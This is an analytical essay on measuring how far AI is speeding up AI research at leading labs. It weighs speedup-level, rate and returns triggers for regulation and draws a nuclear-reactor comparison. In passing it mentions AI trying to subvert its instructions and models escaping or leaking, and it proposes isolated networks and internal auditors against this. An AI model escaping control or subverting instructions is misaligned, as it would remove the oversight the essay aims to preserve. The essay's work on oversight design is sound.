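Chan and colleagues report that AI did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic estimated this share from ratings by its own models, according to its September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

A share of 26 per cent is compatible with almost any speedup. If people did as much work as before and AI's work was equally valuable, the company would get 100 units of work where it used to get 74, or 35 per cent more. Cotra assumes that software progress rises with the square root of labour, so it would be about 1.2 times as fast. If people stopped doing the work that AI took over and did nothing in its place, there would be no speedup. The share also leaves out the help that AI gives people with the other 74 per cent, so the speedup could be much larger than 1.2x.

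OpenAI's figure is 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, the agents would raise research labour to 4.1 times the human contribution, enough to double software progress on Cotra's assumption. But an agent's workday is probably worth less, since people often have to intervene. In software more generally, METR's *Notes* summarise a March finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

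Estimating research progress from the amount of code written requires further assumptions. METR's July estimate that Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled their output came from a note by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, who says that others there disagree with it. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If it still does, and coding and other work can partly replace each other, eight times as much code could mean about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of 8). But if every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output, because the other work would take as long as before. The researcher could then use at most twice as much code, so most of an eightfold increase would add little.

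### Anthropic at about 2x

The best public estimate of a company's speedup multiple comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny reports the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised by a true speedup nearer 1.3x or 3x.

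If METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration is right, the speedup from AI alone is smaller than the total. If the pace doubled, other causes would have raised it to 1.2x without AI, so AI's speedup would be about 1.7x (2 divided by 1.2). With METR's outer values of 1.3x and 3x for the total, AI's speedup would be about 1.2x or 2.1x.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Epoch AI publishes its own benchmark scores, so outsiders can check that trend. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This comparison uses only three models, but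 its data are public and cover nearly the same periods as METR's comparison.

The 1.9x multiple could still partly reflect a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. If this reading is right, a regulator planning for the following year would do better to use 1.6x than 1.9x, because a jump brings capabilities forward only once.

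### No speedup at Google DeepMind

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, as Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*

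The company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say otherwise a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true if AI's help only made up for research getting harder. The multiple would then be 1x against the historical pace but higher against the pace expected without AI. The gains he had in mind may also be more recent than the October data. Until someone gives a figure for the speedup against one of these baselines, the interview is evidence that AI is helping, but not that the pace has risen.

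The public scores fit the October report, though they end before Gemini 4. Google's best score on the Epoch index rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 157.1 in August 2026, which was slower than the industry's rise.

### Was the pace still rising?

A trigger on the rate of increase would depend on a further bend in these curves, and the Epoch index does not show one in 2026. The best score from any company rose by 14.8 points a year between September 2024 and December 2025, and by 15.0 points a year from then until June 2026. No model had beaten the June record by mid-August, when the data end.

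The industry's pace stayed the same while Anthropic's nearly doubled. nostalgebraist explains that OpenAI set most of the records after its own speedup in 2024, and that Anthropic, which sped up a year later, has only recently caught up. The pace of the industry's best models has therefore roughly doubled once, not twice. If Anthropic stays ahead and keeps its present pace, the industry's trend should bend upwards too. A regulator who watched only the industry's best score would see Anthropic's acceleration many months late.

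Anthropic's pace has been roughly constant since its bend. Its best score on the Epoch index rose at 22.8 points a year from September 2025 to February 2026 and at 22.1 points a year from February to June, so the rate of increase was about minus 9 per cent a year. But the standard error on that rate is about 110 percentage points if Epoch AI's margins of error for the three scores are treated as independent, so the true multiple could have been falling fast or doubling every year.

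Other measures do not settle the matter. The faster growth of METR's time horizon began with models from 2024 and 2025, so it is not a further acceleration in 2026. In April, Epoch AI also found one measure with no acceleration, an index based on the WeirdML coding benchmark. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why progress on the benchmark has not sped up. A general speedup in research should eventually appear on these tasks too.

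### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The strongest sign of acceleration in 2026 came from data OpenAI published in November on the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The loss is given as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each actual next token (a word or part of a word), so a lower number means better predictions.

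Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted log-perplexity with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. On these lines, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 in the more than three years before it.

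Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because under them, multiplying training compute by a given factor removes a fixed percentage of the loss above a minimum that no model can go below. Suppose a company's loss is 0.50 above that minimum, and each year's growth in compute removes 20 per cent of the remaining excess. The loss falls by 0.10 in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.064 in the third. To make the loss fall faster every year, let alone seven times as fast, the company would have to add compute or improve its methods much more quickly than before.

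A trigger based on the rate of increase would have fired, because a multiple that rises from 1 to 7.1 within a year has an average rate of increase of 196 per cent. But the fit consists of straight lines, so the pace after February is constant and the rate of increase is zero again. As with the Epoch index, there may be too little data to tell a constant pace from a rising one.

The sevenfold figure is also high because the earlier pace was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models still improved greatly over those years, mostly through training after pretraining. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's best score rose by 14.8 points a year up to December 2025 and by 18.2 points a year from then until April 2026, only about 1.2 times as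 fast. OpenAI's later models could show a larger effect, but none in the data to August beat the April score.

gw's explanation is that OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research at once, which doesn't require any feedback from AI. gw cites a statement to that effect by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a model code-named Spud. It dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, long enough for another large training run of three to four months. gw isn't certain of this account, but considers it the leading hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits a pace that was low for years and then rose suddenly. Feedback from AI would more likely produce a gradual rise, although AI may have helped to fix the problems.

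The measurement may be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company did not correct for the change, the record understates its early progress and exaggerates the later speedup.

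Better data could have lowered the loss too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han used far less compute than a leading company does, so the proportions may differ at full scale. OpenAI's test text is code, so better code data could lower the loss by more than it improved the model in general.

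Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining-loss curve on 4 December, and it also falls over time. The companies use different tokens and data, so the two curves cannot show which company has better models, but each can still show whether its own company is speeding up. Future records may be less reliable if companies agree to limits on loss, because they would have a reason to make their loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that, but might miss subtler methods.

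### Why a bend cannot show the returns

Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together are equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute. If the combined growth then rises to 48-fold a year, the company may have started to increase its compute 16-fold a year, or its efficiency 12-fold. Its capability scores and pretraining loss would follow the same path in both cases, and only records of the compute used for each model could distinguish them.

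Even separating compute from efficiency may be difficult, because some methods work better in larger models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times the compute. A company using such a method could appear to have improved its algorithms when it had only trained a larger model. Davidson expects this distortion to be small if companies measure their efficiency every few months, because their models grow little between measurements.

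METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause for Anthropic, but temporary causes such as hiring or better data could still be responsible. Those causes belong to the outside push rather than to the feedback term.

The Anthropic evidence can still narrow the possibilities. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages, whose strengths multiply to give the loop strength:

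- A more capable model supplies more research labour. Anthropic's research labour grew a great deal while its models gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index, so Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed.
- More labour increases total research effort. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It does not test the view that limited compute will stop the speedup at several times today's pace.
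- More effort produces a more capable model. If causes other than AI made progress easier in late 2025, as METR thinks likely, each unit of effort achieved more than expected.

Someone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should therefore conclude that the third stage is stronger, unless the company's hiring or its computing power for experiments also grew faster. Outsiders lack the data to check whether either did. Davidson thinks an acceleration is now more likely but that it "could still go either way". Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but that is a forecast of the pace, not an estimate of the returns.

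### Which published numbers inform which quantity

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed indicators of how far AI has automated research, how fast AI is progressing and how well people can oversee the process. They recommend using several together because none is a perfect measure. Some figures published since then correspond to their indicators.

| Indicator | What companies or evaluators have published | Quantity it informs |
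|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Rapid improvement, according to METR in November | Capability, which may raise the multiple later |
| Staff surveys | Productivity gain of 4x at Anthropic in April | Effort added by a better model, and so the returns |
| Number of researchers | Only total staff, growing two- to threefold a year | Outside push and r |
| Division of computing power | OpenAI's share for coding agents up 100-fold in six months | Effort supplied by AI, and so the returns |
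| Division of spending between people and capital | Staff costs that do not separate researchers from others | The returns |

Most of these figures are relevant to the returns, but no company has published the full set for the same period. OpenAI has disclosed the most about its agents, while Anthropic has disclosed the most about the productivity its staff report. Combining their figures would accurately describe neither company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments should collect figures on computing and spending confidentially, and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets, but the totals could hide that one company's loop had crossed the threshold.

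The paper also recommends trials that compare people working with and without AI, though these take much more effort than surveys. Other indicators, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions or tries to subvert its instructions, show whether people still control the research. That matters at any speed, but it doesn't help estimate any of the three quantities.

The readings below combine the published estimates with the calculations from Epoch AI's scores. The confidence ratings are judgements.

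| Trigger | Reading in 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup multiple at Anthropic | About 2x, or 1.7x from AI alone | Moderate for the total, low for AI's part |
| Speedup multiple at Google DeepMind | About 1x in October | Low, as the company published no multiple and its chief later credited AI with recent gains |
| Rate of increase, capability index | Near zero from late 2025 to June | Low, because the error is larger than any plausible trend |
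| Rate of increase, OpenAI's pretraining loss | A sevenfold jump in pace around February, then no clear change | Moderate that pretraining sped up, low that AI caused it |
| Returns to research | Loop strength of about 0.56, below the threshold of 1 | Very low |

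## Which trigger fires first, and can they be combined?

Based on evidence from 2026, a threshold on the level of speedup would have fired at Anthropic or come very close, a threshold on the rate of increase would have fired briefly for OpenAI's pretraining loss, and a threshold on the returns to research would not have fired anywhere. Nobody knows the true values, so the triggers are easier to compare using hypothetical companies whose values are known exactly.

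### Three companies

Suppose the baseline pace is 1.1 a year, so a company at 1x triples its algorithmic efficiency every year. The level trigger fires when the speedup multiple reaches 2x, the rate trigger when the multiple is growing by more than 50 per cent a year, and the returns trigger when the total elasticity, E, exceeds 1. The danger level is again 10x.

If outside inputs are constant, the equation linking the three quantities reduces to ṁ = (E − 1) × 1.1 × m². Its solution, for a multiple that starts at m₀ and a constant E, is

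m(t) = m₀ / (1 − (E − 1) × 1.1 × m₀ × t).

At the first company, automating a batch of research tasks gave a large boost that is now fading. The second company has a small speedup but a self-sustaining loop. The third has a weak loop, but an investment boom suddenly triples its outside push.

| Company | Starting multiple | E | Outside push, per year | Level trigger | Rate trigger | Returns trigger | Outcome |
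|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading boost | 5x | 0.7 | 0 | At once | Never | Never | 1.9x after a year |
| Self-sustaining loop | 1.2x | 1.3 | 0 | Month 12 | Month 6 | At once | 10x in month 27 |
| Investment boom | 1x | 0.7 | Jumps from 0.33 to 1.0 | Month 16 | At once | Never | Levels off near 3x |

Each trigger fires first at a different company. At the company with the fading boost, the speedup multiple drops below 2x in month 11, but by the end of the year the company has made almost three years of progress at the baseline rate. A regulator who watched only the returns to research would have done nothing. The rate trigger may have fired while the multiple was climbing to 5x, but it can't fire after that.

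At the company with the self-sustaining loop, the returns trigger gives 27 months' warning of 10x, the rate trigger 20 and the level trigger about 15. The level and returns triggers fire at different times because, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* concludes, fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a feedback loop has crossed its threshold.

In the investment boom, the multiple initially grows by 67 per cent a year. That growth slows as the multiple rises, and it falls below 50 per cent in month 8. The multiple doesn't reach 2x until month 16, so neither threshold is exceeded for about eight months. An alarm should therefore stay in force until someone has investigated it, even if the reading falls back.

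Which trigger fires first can also vary within one kind of company. In a self-sustaining loop with constant outside inputs, the multiple's growth rate passes 50 per cent a year before the multiple reaches 2x only if E is above about 1.23. If E were 1.1 instead of 1.3, the level trigger would fire after three years and the rate trigger after five and a half.

The formula also assumes that E never changes, an assumption that matters more in longer forecasts. In Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, the returns, r, fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency. They reach zero at a ceiling between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements away. Suppose the company with the self-sustaining loop has automated all its research, with a λ of 1.3 and a β of 1. Its multiple would peak at about 2x under the nearest ceiling and just under 5x under the farthest, so it would never reach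 10x. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.3, E also starts at 1.3, but the peaks would be about 4x and 36x. The returns trigger would fire on the first day in all four cases.

### What measurement delay does to the order

In practice, measurements arrive late. Suppose a regulator measures the level as an average over the past six months, and the rate by comparing that average with the previous six months' average. Estimating E takes a year, because auditors need spending records that cover more than one development cycle and may also need a trial.

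| Trigger | Self-sustaining loop, exact | Self-sustaining loop, measured | Investment boom, exact | Investment boom, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 16 | Month 19 |
| Rate | Month 6 | Month 12 | At once | Month 8 |
| Returns | At once | Month 12 | Never | Never |

With the year's delay, the returns trigger no longer fires before the rate trigger, and it fires only three months before the level trigger. If the regulator could read the level without delay, the returns trigger would not fire before the level trigger either. In the investment boom, the measured rate rises above 50 per cent at about the time the true rate falls back below it.

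How much the delay matters depends on the strength of the loop. If a company starts at 1.2x and its outside inputs stay constant, a returns trigger with no delay would fire 0.30/(E − 1) years before the multiple reached 2x.

| E | Multiple reaches 2x | Multiple reaches 10x | Time left before 10x when a year-old estimate of E arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Month 36 | Month 80 | 68 months |
| 1.3 | Month 12 | Month 27 | 15 months |
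| 1.6 | Month 6 | Month 13 | 6 weeks |

A returns trigger therefore still gives early warning of a slow acceleration, but almost none of a fast one, when early warning matters most. An E of 1.6 would also make the multiple grow by 79 per cent a year from the start, so the rate trigger would fire as soon as someone could measure that growth.

Late data can also make the returns trigger fire at the wrong company. Suppose auditors at the company with the investment boom see the multiple growing by 67 per cent a year but still have last year's figure of 0.33 for the outside push. They will calculate E as 1 + (0.67 − 0.33)/1.1, or 1.31, almost the same as at the company whose loop is self-sustaining. The trigger could also fail to fire at the self-sustaining company, where the multiple starts out growing by 40 per cent a year. If that company persuaded its auditors that the outside push was 0.40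 a year, they would put E at exactly 1.

If β is 1 and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, even an up-to-date estimate of 1.3 would leave about a 35 per cent chance that the loop was still below the threshold.

### Rules that use more than one quantity

Combining several measures might compensate for the weaknesses of each. The next table shows the results of applying five rules to the same companies with the same measurement delays. The fading boost is assumed to have begun with an overnight jump from 1x to 5x.

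| Rule | Fading boost | Self-sustaining loop | Investment boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month average of 2x | Month 2 | Month 15 | Month 19 |
| Three years' progress in 18 months | Month 7 | Month 20 | Month 26 |
| 2x, or 1.6x if growing by over 50 per cent a year | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 13 |
| 2x and E above 1 | Never | Month 15 | Never |
| 2x or E above 1 | Month 2 | Month 12 | Month 19 |

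**Persistence.** Forethought requires three years of progress in 18 months to screen out lucky streaks. Suppose one large training run raises a company's multiple to 3x for three months, and then it returns to 1x. The six-month average reaches 2x, but the company makes only two years of progress in 18 months, so the longer test does not fire. At the company with the self-sustaining loop, the longer test delays the warning by five months, leaving only seven before 10x. A regulator could use both tests, the short one to start temporary measures and the long one to extend them. Forethought notes that many of its safeguards might be needed even if something other than AI caused the speedup.

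**A lower level when growth is fast.** The rule that fires at 1.6x if the multiple is growing quickly detects the self-sustaining loop three months earlier than the plain level does. With exact readings, it would not fire for the investment boom until 2x, because growth there has slowed to 47 per cent a year when the multiple reaches 1.6x. With six-month averages, the measured growth rate is still above 50 per cent at that point, and the rule fires at both companies within a month of each other. The rule is therefore useful for earlier warning, but it can't identify the cause of a speedup.

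A rule that requires both a high level and strong returns avoids restricting a company whose speedup will soon fade. But it also does nothing about that company's first year, when it makes more progress than either of the others does in theirs. Anthropic's current policy resembles this rule, since it requires both a doubled pace and a trend that seems likely to bring greater acceleration. A rule that requires only one of the two conditions fires at all three companies, and earlier for the self-sustaining loop. But it also fires whenever an error pushes either measurement over its threshold. If three triggers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, at least one would go off falsely in 27 per cent of years.

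That rate of false alarms would be intolerable if every alarm required a pause, but it would matter much less if some led only to a closer look.

### How nuclear reactors do it

Nuclear regulators have long used a level and a rate together. A reactor's power is a level, and the reactor is critical when its chain reaction just sustains itself, meaning a reproduction number of 1. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes two automatic shutdowns in its model specifications for one family of American reactors, one for high power and another for power that rises too fast. The model value for the rate is 2.6 decades (factors of ten) a minute, or about 400-fold each minute.

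The specifications don't include a shutdown for becoming critical, because a reactor has to be critical to run normally. The danger comes from too much power, or from power rising too quickly for the operators and cooling systems to handle. An AI company whose loop has crossed the threshold also isn't necessarily in immediate danger, but unlike reactor operators, it has no proven way to hold the loop at the threshold.

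NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation*, which explains the reasoning behind an earlier edition of the specifications, treats the rate as less important than the level. The rate-based shutdown is a backup to a limit that operators already have to follow during startup, and the accident analyses do not rely on it. It is also switched off at both ends of the power range. Below a millionth of full power, the detectors count too few neutrons to measure growth reliably. Above roughly an eighth of full power, heating weakens the reaction, so very rapid growth is unlikely. A rule for AI could similarly ignore the rate of increase when the speedup is below, say, 1.2x, where small errors look like rapid growth. There is no equivalent reason to ignore it at high speedups, since no known effect limits the growth of AI research as reliably.

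The high-power shutdown has an adjustable threshold. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual, gives the example of a reactor running at 20 per cent power with a shutdown threshold of 30 per cent. An alarm sounds at 26 per cent, and the operator must press a button to raise the threshold to 40 per cent before increasing power further. The threshold drops automatically as power falls, but it has to be raised manually.

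An AI regulator could copy this by approving increases of only 0.5x at a time. This would let it control the speed of the increase by measuring only the level. The company with the self-sustaining loop would reach 1.5x in month 6, 2x in month 12, 2.5x in month 16 and 3x in month 18. The time between approvals would shrink, which would show the acceleration without a separate estimate of the rate. If a review took three months, the company would reach 3x before the review that began at 2.5x was finished, and would have to wait.

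Reactor engineers also set each threshold below the point where they need the shutdown to happen, to allow for instrument error and sensor delay. In the self-sustaining loop, the true multiple is already about 2.4x when its six-month average reaches 2x. To act at a true 2x, the regulator would have to set the threshold on the average at about 1.7x. The right margin depends on how fast the multiple is growing, so the regulator has another use for the rate even if it never triggers anything itself.

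Finally, the system handles disagreement between instruments separately from the choice of what to measure. Four channels measure each quantity, and the reactor shuts down if any two of them show that the quantity has crossed its threshold, even if every other quantity is normal. One high reading for each of two different quantities is not enough.

Suppose each of four measurements has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real crossing, and the errors are independent. Requiring at least two to show a crossing before issuing a warning reduces the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent and of a miss to 0.4 per cent. Requiring all four would almost eliminate false alarms but miss 34 per cent of real crossings.

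For the speedup multiple, the four channels could be a company's internal capability index, a public index, a measure of algorithmic efficiency and an outside evaluator's own tests. Their errors would not be independent, because several would use the same models and benchmarks. The NRC requires electrical and physical separation between channels to keep their failures independent. Combining channels would help less for AI than in the example, but two measurements that share few benchmarks would still be better evidence than one.

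The comparison with a reactor has limits. A reactor's instruments respond quickly enough for the control rods to fall into the core and shut it down before damage occurs, but measuring AI progress takes months. A company that pauses unnecessarily could also lose its lead. The reactor's thresholds come from a detailed analysis of what the fuel can withstand, and nobody has an equivalent analysis for AI research.

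### Matching each signal to a response

The strength of evidence needed for a response depends on how its burden compares with the harm it would prevent. If the burden of preparing for a self-sustaining loop is a twentieth of that harm, preparing is worthwhile when there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the loop has crossed the threshold. A pause whose burden is half the harm it would prevent needs at least a 50 per cent chance. The 2026 estimate of the loop strength implies a chance of about 20 per cent, which is enough to justify the preparations but not the pause.

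Chan and colleagues list many possible measures but don't assign them to particular triggers. They sort the information companies might have to report into three groups by purpose. Data on spending and on bottlenecks such as computing power would help assess how likely an intelligence explosion is. AI's share of research and the pace of progress would help detect when one begins. Information about internal deployment decisions, oversight of AI systems and incidents would show whether people are still in control. The first group corresponds to the returns to research, and the second mostly to the level of speedup and its rate of increase. None of the three triggers covers the last group, so a serious incident should be able to start a response however fast research is moving.

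Their other proposals can be matched to the triggers according to what each quantity shows.

| Signal | What it shows | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loop strength near or above 1 | The speedup may soon grow without more outside inputs | Fuller reporting, trials, auditors placed inside the company |
| Multiple growing fast | Little time may be left | Emergency plans, isolated computing environments, tested ways to pause research workloads |
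| Multiple at or above the agreed level | Outsiders have less time for each advance | Conditions on further development, outside evaluation before internal use, limits on capability gains |

Estimates of the returns to research are so uncertain that they are better suited to starting an inquiry than to ending a company's research. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside parties could work inside some AI companies to audit or supervise their research, and compare this with what nuclear and banking regulators do. These auditors could find out whether a fast-growing speedup multiple came from a feedback loop or from new data centres. But estimating the returns requires data on spending, so some reporting has to begin before any trigger fires. Chan and colleagues think the strongest requirements are most justified for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above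 some meaningful level of it. Those companies could have a light reporting duty from the start, which the trigger could then extend.

A rapid increase in the AI research speedup is a reason to get safeguards ready sooner, whatever the cause. Chan and colleagues propose working out with data-centre operators how to pause particular AI research workloads. They also suggest running some automated research on networks with no outside connection, so that models cannot escape or leak. Both measures take time to set up, and fairly little is wasted if the speedup then levels off. A regulator could finish and test them after the rate of increase triggers a warning, without yet requiring a company to use them.

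**Level and restrictions.** Restrictions should depend mainly on the level, because it measures the loss of time that makes them necessary. A company above the threshold might have to show that it monitors its automated research closely, and accept a limit on how far capabilities can rise in a given period. Forethought also suggests requiring the company to use at least twice as much computing power to run AI that works on alignment (making AI act as intended) as to run AI that improves capabilities. It considers this the least certain of its proposals, partly because the two kinds of work may be hard to separate.

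With 2x as the threshold for restrictions, this arrangement would treat the three companies differently. The company with the fading boost would face restrictions from month 2 until about month 14, when its six-month average fell back below 2x. For the company with the self-sustaining loop, inquiry and preparation would both start in month 12 and restrictions in month 15, a year before its speedup reached 10x. For the company with the investment boom, preparation would start in month 8, giving auditors almost a year to find the cause before restrictions began in month 19. These dates assume that the regulator's actions don't change any company's course.

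In the self-sustaining case, only three months separate the inquiry from the restrictions. A regulator that needed six months to prepare would have to begin at a lower multiple, accept a lower threshold on the rate, or do some of the work before any alarm. A loop strength that was rising but still below 1 would be a reasonable basis for starting early.

### Would a combined rule work as law?

The main objection to combining triggers is that a single number is easier to pass into law and harder to dispute. A legislature could debate a 2x threshold much more easily than a rule that also involves growth over two measurement periods and an estimated elasticity, and each added quantity gives a company something else to contest. Germany could apply its infection threshold automatically because everyone knew which count to use, whereas the British formula, which added R to the number of infections,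 left the decision to officials' judgement.

The objection is strongest against rules that require several conditions at once. A company could avoid restrictions under such a rule by successfully disputing any one condition, and the returns to research would be the obvious one to dispute. The objection is also strong against a single score that combines the level, the rate of increase and the returns, because the weights would have no clear meaning.

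The law could attach a separate consequence to each trigger. A speedup of 2x would bring restrictions, fast growth in the speedup would bring preparation, and a high estimate of the returns to research would bring an inquiry. Each part would be about as simple as a rule with one trigger. The returns are the hardest to measure and would have the mildest consequence, so a company would have less to gain from disputing the estimate, and an error in its favour would not cancel the restrictions based on the level.

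A law on AI could name the quantities and consequences but leave the thresholds to a technical body, which could revise them as measurements improve. The NRC's model specifications do something similar. They fix which quantities must trigger a shutdown but let each plant set many of the values from its own safety analysis.

But discretion over thresholds would make it easier for a government to favour one company, the abuse that Chan and colleagues warn about. Requiring the same published thresholds for every company and a public explanation of each change would limit this danger. Companies could still dispute the baseline, even if the law contained only one trigger. A company that was above 2x on one baseline and below it on another would have a reason to challenge the choice in court.
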